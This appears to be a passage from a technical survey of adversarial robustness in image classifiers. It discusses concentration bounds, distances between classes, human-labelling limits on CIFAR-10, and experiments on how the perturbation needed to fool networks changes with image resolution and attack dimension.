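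Certificates avoid this problem because they are proofs. According to *LipNeXt*, an earlier network, AOL Large, correctly classifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 test images with a proof that no L2 perturbation of up to 108/255 changes the answer. If the images were uniform noise, at most 14.4% of any class occupying no more than half the cube could be safe at that budget. So at least one CIFAR-10 class must have a peak density of 3 or more. This bound is far smaller than the estimates from image volumes, but it doesn't depend on fitting boxes or density models.

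The noise bound also ranks the two CIFAR-10 budgets in the wrong order. It guarantees far more failures at 0.5 in L2 than at 8/255 in L-infinity, yet networks lose much more accuracy at 8/255, and Bunzel describes the L2 budget as the weaker threat. The L-infinity bound must hold even for classifiers that use a single coordinate, whereas trained networks combine many coordinates, which makes them easier to attack in that norm.

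CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images, have the same 3,072 coordinates, and are tested with the same perturbation budget. Yet the best network keeps only 57% of its ordinary accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, compared with 79% on CIFAR-10. Concentration can't easily explain this difference, because it depends on the inputs and not on how finely people label them. More likely causes are that the CIFAR-100 classes are harder to tell apart and have fewer training images each.

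### Distances between images of different classes

The transport bounds depend on pairs of images from different classes that are at most 2ε apart. Measuring the smallest distance between classes therefore tests a budget without an isoperimetric inequality. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports this measurement for the L-infinity norm.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Twice the usual budget |
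|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.063 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.031 |

The closest CIFAR-10 pair is more than three times as far apart as the maximum distance at which perturbations of 8/255 could cause a conflict. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets, for example by giving each point the label of its nearest training image. They attribute the failures of real networks to training methods that either don't find such a classifier or find one that doesn't generalize well.

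The margin is smallest on MNIST, where the closest two images from different classes cannot be perturbed into the same image at a budget of 0.3 but could be at 0.37. The ImageNet comparison uses Restricted ImageNet, which merges related classes into a few broad groups, such as dogs and birds. This makes the result more favourable than it would be on the full dataset, which has many pairs of similar classes and some images that could reasonably belong to either.

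Later transport calculations extend the test to L2. They give a minimum error rate of 0% on the CIFAR-10 training images at a budget of 2, which implies that few if any pairs from different classes are within a distance of 4, or eight times the usual budget. The test is of little use in L0 because two photographs of the same scene can differ slightly in nearly every coordinate, so even images that look identical may be almost as far apart as possible.

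Unseen images could lie closer together, as with the transport bounds, but Yang and colleagues found a similar CIFAR-10 distance, 0.22, between test and training images. Concentration around a classifier's errors is also possible when classes are separated, but the sample estimates show little sign of it.

### Whether people still see the original class

The leaderboard compares a network's answer with the label of the original image, assuming that a perturbation within the budget doesn't change what the picture shows. If people would label some attacked images differently, a network that matches human judgement would be marked wrong on them, so 100% robust accuracy would not be a sensible goal.

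Almost all pixels in MNIST digits are close to black or white. After an L-infinity perturbation of 0.3, a white pixel has a brightness of at least 0.7 and a black one at most 0.3, so a threshold at 0.5 recovers the original digit. But people don't apply a threshold when they read digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered digits so that people gave them a different label, while networks with certified robustness kept the old one. These networks were too stable because the perturbation budget included changes that mattered to people.

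Under a sparse budget of 200 pixels, an image's correct label can also change, because that many pixels are enough for a small, recognisable line drawing. An attacker who wants to fool a network will rarely use them this way.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best evidence comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024). Bartoldson and co-authors trained the network at the top of the leaderboard and showed people the attacked images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some attacks produce images that no longer match their original label. Their scaling laws, which predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data, level off at about the same point.

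This is consistent with the distances between classes, because a picture of a cat becomes ambiguous at the edge of what people call a cat, which can be much closer than the nearest picture of a dog. The 32 by 32 photographs are also blurry, and some are hard to identify even before an attack.

The 90% figure also limits what any concentration theorem could guarantee here. Such a theorem applies to human labelling too, so if it guaranteed failures on half of all CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, perturbations of that size could change the labels people give to half of the images. The study found far fewer such changes, but its attacks targeted a network, and attacks designed to mislead people might succeed more often.

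The sample-based limit of 93.7% uses the error-region definition, under which a classifier is right to change its answer when the true label changes. The leaderboard counts that change as a failure, so the realistic limit at 8/255 under its rule is closer to 90%, and the best network is about 16 points below that.

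## Testing whether robustness falls as image resolution rises

Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies the number of coordinates by 39. For a class with a fixed peak density, the L2 bound predicts a constant radius and a 39-fold fall in the MSE. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the experiment in 2026, the MSE needed to fool their most robust networks fell by a factor of 6 to 23, depending on the dataset. But some of the networks needed larger L2 perturbations as resolution rose. Theories that assume nothing about the data also predict a constant L2 radius, so the trend alone can't show that concentration is the cause.

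### Designing a fair comparison

MNIST classifiers are easier to defend than ImageNet classifiers, but the datasets differ in content as well as image size, so a fair test uses the same pictures at several resolutions. Researchers can enlarge small images by copying pixels, which adds coordinates but no detail. They can also shrink large photographs, in which case the larger versions have more coordinates and more detail.

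The attack must be able to use its whole perturbation budget at every image size. Most of these experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps chosen to increase the classifier's error. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) found in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* that some standard step sizes were too small for the attack to reach the edge of the allowed region, which has radius ε. If T steps of L2 length η behave like a random walk, they cover a distance of only about η√T, so the team set η to 2ε/√T.

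The test should include adversarially trained networks, because ordinary ones may be fragile for reasons that better training would remove. The limit on perturbation size during training also has to scale with the image. Keeping the perturbation's mean squared error constant as images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side means multiplying the L2 limit by 6.25.

A useful control needs no new training. Take a network for 64-pixel images and add a layer in front that averages each 4 × 4 block of a 256-pixel image. By the same argument as for enlarged digits, fooling the combined network takes at least four times the L2 norm, or at least the same MSE, as fooling the original. If the averaged photographs match the small ones, the best achievable robustness at a given MSE can't fall as resolution rises. Any fall among trained networks must then come from how people build or train them. (Uniform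 noise is different, because averaging it produces a nearly uniform grey and not a smaller noise image.)

### Enlarged images

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images enlarged to several sizes. With ordinary training, the networks were more fragile at larger sizes, although they differed only in the fully connected layer. Adversarial training kept the mean squared error needed to fool them about constant, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier.

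The adversarially trained networks also switched abruptly from robust to vulnerable as the perturbation budget grew. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks operate near the fundamental limit, based on this abrupt switch and the constant MSE. The constant MSE is weak evidence for that, because it would also appear if the networks fell short of the limit by the same factor at every image size.

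Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. They kept the number of network parameters constant and dilated the convolutions so that each covered a similar part of the image at every size. With a fixed limit on the change to each coordinate, ordinary networks became more vulnerable as the images grew. This effect weakened and eventually disappeared as adversarial training became stronger. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then about the same at every size, as if the network had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels a side.

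Clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) did not depend on image size. It began to fall only when the training was strong enough to nearly remove the effect of image size on robustness. The attacks in this test changed each coordinate by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of a brightness step, so the results may not carry over to larger budgets such as 8/255.

### Photographs from 64 to 400 pixels

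Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images from the VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used four types of network, each with an ordinary version, an adversarially trained version, and two versions that cleaned the input first, one by JPEG compression and the other by denoising. Across the three datasets and four sizes, this made 192 networks.

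The researchers used a PGD attack to search for the smallest perturbation that changed a network's label for each test image it had classified correctly. They reported the MSE needed to fool the network on 90% of these images. As image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this MSE fell by a factor of 5.6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB for the most robust network at each size. The MSE needed to fool the network on other percentages of the images also fell.

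The last two factors compare different types of network, because the most robust type changes with image size. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, robustness on VegSeed also falls by a factor of 5.6.

The L2 norm is the square root of the MSE times n. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the MSE was 3.16 × 10^−4 at 64 pixels, where n is 12,288, so the L2 norm is 1.97. At 400 pixels, the MSE was 5.68 × 10^−5 and n is 480,000, so the L2 norm is 5.22. The table gives L2 norms for several networks.

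| Dataset and network | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 | MSE falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 | 5.6 |
| VegSeed, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.72 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 | 5.6 |
| VegSeed, EfficientNet, adversarial training | 2.86 | 1.83 | 3.04 | 3.24 | 30 |
| Food-30, MobileNet, ordinary training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 28 |
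| ResynthDB, MobileNet, adversarial training | 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 342 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 235 |
| Prediction at fixed peak density | constant | constant | constant | constant | 39 |

The ordinary MobileNet on Food-30 comes close to the fixed-density prediction, but the bound can't explain this, because peak density rises steeply with image size. At the density measured for 64-pixel VegSeed images, the bound requires an L2 budget of 84, while the attacks needed less than 3.

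On ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which image generator produced a picture, two adversarially trained networks were more fragile at higher resolution even in L2. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a classifier relies on weak cues. Shrinking the images probably removes many of the fine traces that generators leave. A network given the full-size image can use those traces, but a very small perturbation may disguise them.

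The Food-30 networks are also less robust than the averaging control should be. With an averaging layer in front, fooling the 64-pixel ResNet-50 should require a perturbation with an L2 norm of at least 7.9 on 256-pixel images and 12.3 on 400-pixel images. The networks trained at those sizes required only 4.12 and 5.22. The control would have the lower clean accuracy of the 64-pixel network, and its averaged images would differ slightly from that network's training images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that geometry did not force the MSE down.

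The limit on the attack during adversarial training may explain part of the shortfall. The attack took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If that is the L2 length of each step, the perturbation's L2 norm could not exceed 2 at any resolution. That caps the MSE at 3.3 × 10^−4 at 64 pixels and 8.3 × 10^−6 at 400, so the higher-resolution networks would have trained against much weaker attacks per coordinate.

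An earlier experiment, which set the training budget per coordinate, had the opposite result. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged ImageNet classes into 12 groups, with about 80,000 photographs at 256 pixels a side, and shrank the photographs to lower resolutions. Ordinary networks again became more vulnerable as resolution rose. With adversarial training, however, networks achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness at the higher resolutions, so shrinking the images first gave worse results. The two experiments also used different data, networks and attack sizes, so the training budget is only one possible reason their results differ.

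*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) tested networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10 at several input sizes. Robustness generally declined as the images grew, but under every attack except one, it was also worse when the images were very small.

Some of the 192 networks used a frozen image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. These networks first resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder always had 150,528 inputs. The MSE needed to fool the ordinary versions still fell by a factor of 6.5 on Food-30, 10 on VegSeed and 26 on ResynthDB, which a growing number of encoder inputs can't explain. The cause could be the extra detail in the larger originals or, if the attack came before the resizing, the extra coordinates available to the attacker.

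### Forcing a particular wrong label

The attacks so far succeed with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular one, whose region may fill much less than half the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the L2 bound to this case by assuming that every label covers at least a share V₀ of the cube, however large n is. An extra L2 distance of

√(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to expand the target region to half the cube, after which the usual argument applies. For 15 labels with equal shares, the extra distance is 0.93. It becomes negligible relative to an L2 budget that grows as √n, but not relative to a fixed one.

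The theorem has the same peak-density factor as the untargeted bound, so it is also vacuous for these images. Its assumption about V₀ is doubtful too. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial part of the cube, but their measurements show that the images of a class occupy a tiny volume. A classifier could label every image correctly and still assign almost all the remaining space to a single label.

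Averaged over target classes, targeted attacks on the most robust Food-30 networks needed 3.6 times the untargeted MSE at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On ResynthDB the ratio was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The difference in MSE between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank with resolution on all three datasets, but the difference in L2 norm grew on two of them, rising from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30.

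### Gradients that grow with the number of inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the trend to how networks' weights are initialized. A neuron that sums n inputs usually starts with random weights of about 1/√n, so that the size of its output doesn't grow with n. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction that raises the output adds about ε/√n per input, or ε√n in total. The same ε therefore has 6.25 times the effect on a 400×400 image that it has on a 64×64 one.

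They prove that this scaling holds at the start of training for a wide range of networks, however their layers are arranged. The L2 norm of the gradient, which measures how fast the output can change per unit of L2 distance, does not depend on n. A fixed change in output therefore requires a fixed L2 distance, so the MSE falls as 1/n. The prediction matches the one for a class with a fixed peak density but needs no assumption about the images.

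Training only partly removes the effect. In the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment, the sum of the absolute gradients stopped depending on image size for the training images, but it still grew as √n for test images. Away from the training images, the networks seem to behave roughly as they did before training.

Changing the architecture can also improve robustness. Many networks reduce image size by skipping positions, while average pooling replaces each block of values with its mean. If a block contains *a* values, averaging gives each a weight of 1/*a*, much smaller than the random weights of about 1/√*a*. Theory predicts that the growth with *n* disappears if a network reduces each channel to a single value using only average pooling. In tests on CIFAR-10, with 20 networks per design, average pooling improved robustness, though less than predicted, with nearly the same accuracy. The data were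 the same for each design, so the improvement came from the architecture.

### Attacks confined to some of the dimensions

Godfrey and colleagues varied the number of dimensions available to the attacker instead of the image size. They confined PGD attacks to m randomly chosen coordinates, or to random m-dimensional subspaces, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For a budget ε in the Lp norm with p above 1, the success rate depended almost entirely on

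ε · (m/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Confining an attack to m of the n coordinates has about the same effect as multiplying the L2 budget by √(m/n) or the L-infinity budget by m/n. An attack confined to 10% of the coordinates is therefore about as limited as one with 32% of the original L2 budget or 10% of the original L-infinity budget.

A linear classifier follows the same rule. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the largest change in its output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and a random tenth of the coordinates has about a tenth of that sum. In L2, the largest change depends on the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is why the formula has a square root. Godfrey and colleagues take the close match as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly around each input.

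They also compared their results with the formula of Shafahi and colleagues, which does not depend on m for L2 and L-infinity. They do not conclude that the two are inconsistent, because Shafahi and colleagues derive the formula through a series of inequalities, and it is unclear how slightly different approximations would change the prediction. The results also can't replace a test of resolution, because confining an attack leaves the network unchanged, whereas changing the image size requires training a new one.

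### 1/√n laws for linear classifiers and random networks

Some perturbations change the true label as well as the classifier's answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, exclude these by allowing only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. Both the true rule and the learned one are linear. For independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/n, the share of inputs with such an attack within L2 distance ε is

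2Φ(ε√n · √(1 − m²)) − 1,

where m is now the correlation between the true and learned weights. At m = 0.9, a distance of 5.9/√n is enough for 99% of inputs. If the coordinates have variance 1 instead, this becomes 5.9 at every n, so it is another constant L2 radius. Only a perfectly aligned classifier, with m = 1, has no such attacks.

The radius still depends on the data, because it is proportional to the spread of the inputs along the learned weights. A classifier is therefore harder to fool if its weights point in a direction along which images vary a lot.

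*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) applies concentration to the network's random weights, which avoids assumptions about the data. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and every rotation of random weights is equally likely. If the later layers treat positive and negative values symmetrically, half of the rotated inputs get a positive output and half get a negative one. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then shows that, for most inputs, some small rotation flips the sign of the output.

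For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, the theorem gives an adversarial perturbation of at most 24% of the image's L2 norm with 99% probability. At 150,528 inputs, this falls to 3.4%. But for a convolutional network, the bound depends mainly on the number of channels at each position, and a colour photograph has only three. Even with four channels, the bound is several times the image's norm. The theorem also applies only to untrained networks.

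### The region a network assigns to a class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes that networks are fragile because they confidently assign far too many inputs to each class. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a network labeled it "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They then measured the dimension of the resulting images using the participation ratio, which they also used for photographs.

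For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region had about 3,060 out of 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of a class had about 10. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it had more than 130,000 out of 150,528, while photographs had about 20. CLIP's region for a string of gibberish was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Some of the samples looked like the intended animal, but only in the lowest-dimensional regions of robust networks.

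The correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility, because fragility may instead cause the high participation ratio. If a slight change is enough to make a network confident about noise, the finished samples are still almost noise, which varies in nearly every direction. The 90% confidence threshold also selects a much more exclusive region for robust networks, which typically have only 60–70% confidence in photographs they classify correctly.

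A toy model in the paper treats the region as an ellipsoid in a random position. In 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A squared distance of 50 is still an L2 distance of about 7, which is 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the model captures the direction of the effect but not its size.

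### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the networks or from geometry and the data. The averaging control partly settles this, because it shows that raising the resolution of the same photographs doesn't tighten the limit on robustness at a given MSE. The experiments in the table could separate the remaining explanations.

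| Experiment | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Keep the MSE of the training attacks the same at every size | If the fall in MSE disappears, the training budget was too small |
| Compare copied pixels with real detail at the same image size | An equal fall points to the number of inputs, and a fall only with real detail points to reliance on fine cues |
| Replace position-skipping with average pooling | If gradients and vulnerability both stop growing with size, the architecture is responsible |
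| Confine attacks on 256-pixel images to perturbations that are constant on 4 × 4 blocks | If the attack needs much more than 4 times the L2 norm, the network is relying on fine detail |
| Shrink the confident region without training on attacked images | If robustness improves, the region's dimension is a cause and not just a symptom |

The factor of 4 in the block experiment comes from Godfrey and colleagues' rule. The blocks leave the attacker one sixteenth of the dimensions, so fooling a network that is equally sensitive in all directions would require √16 = 4 times the L2 norm. ResynthDB would be a good place to start, because fine traces probably matter most there and its networks lost robustness even in L2.
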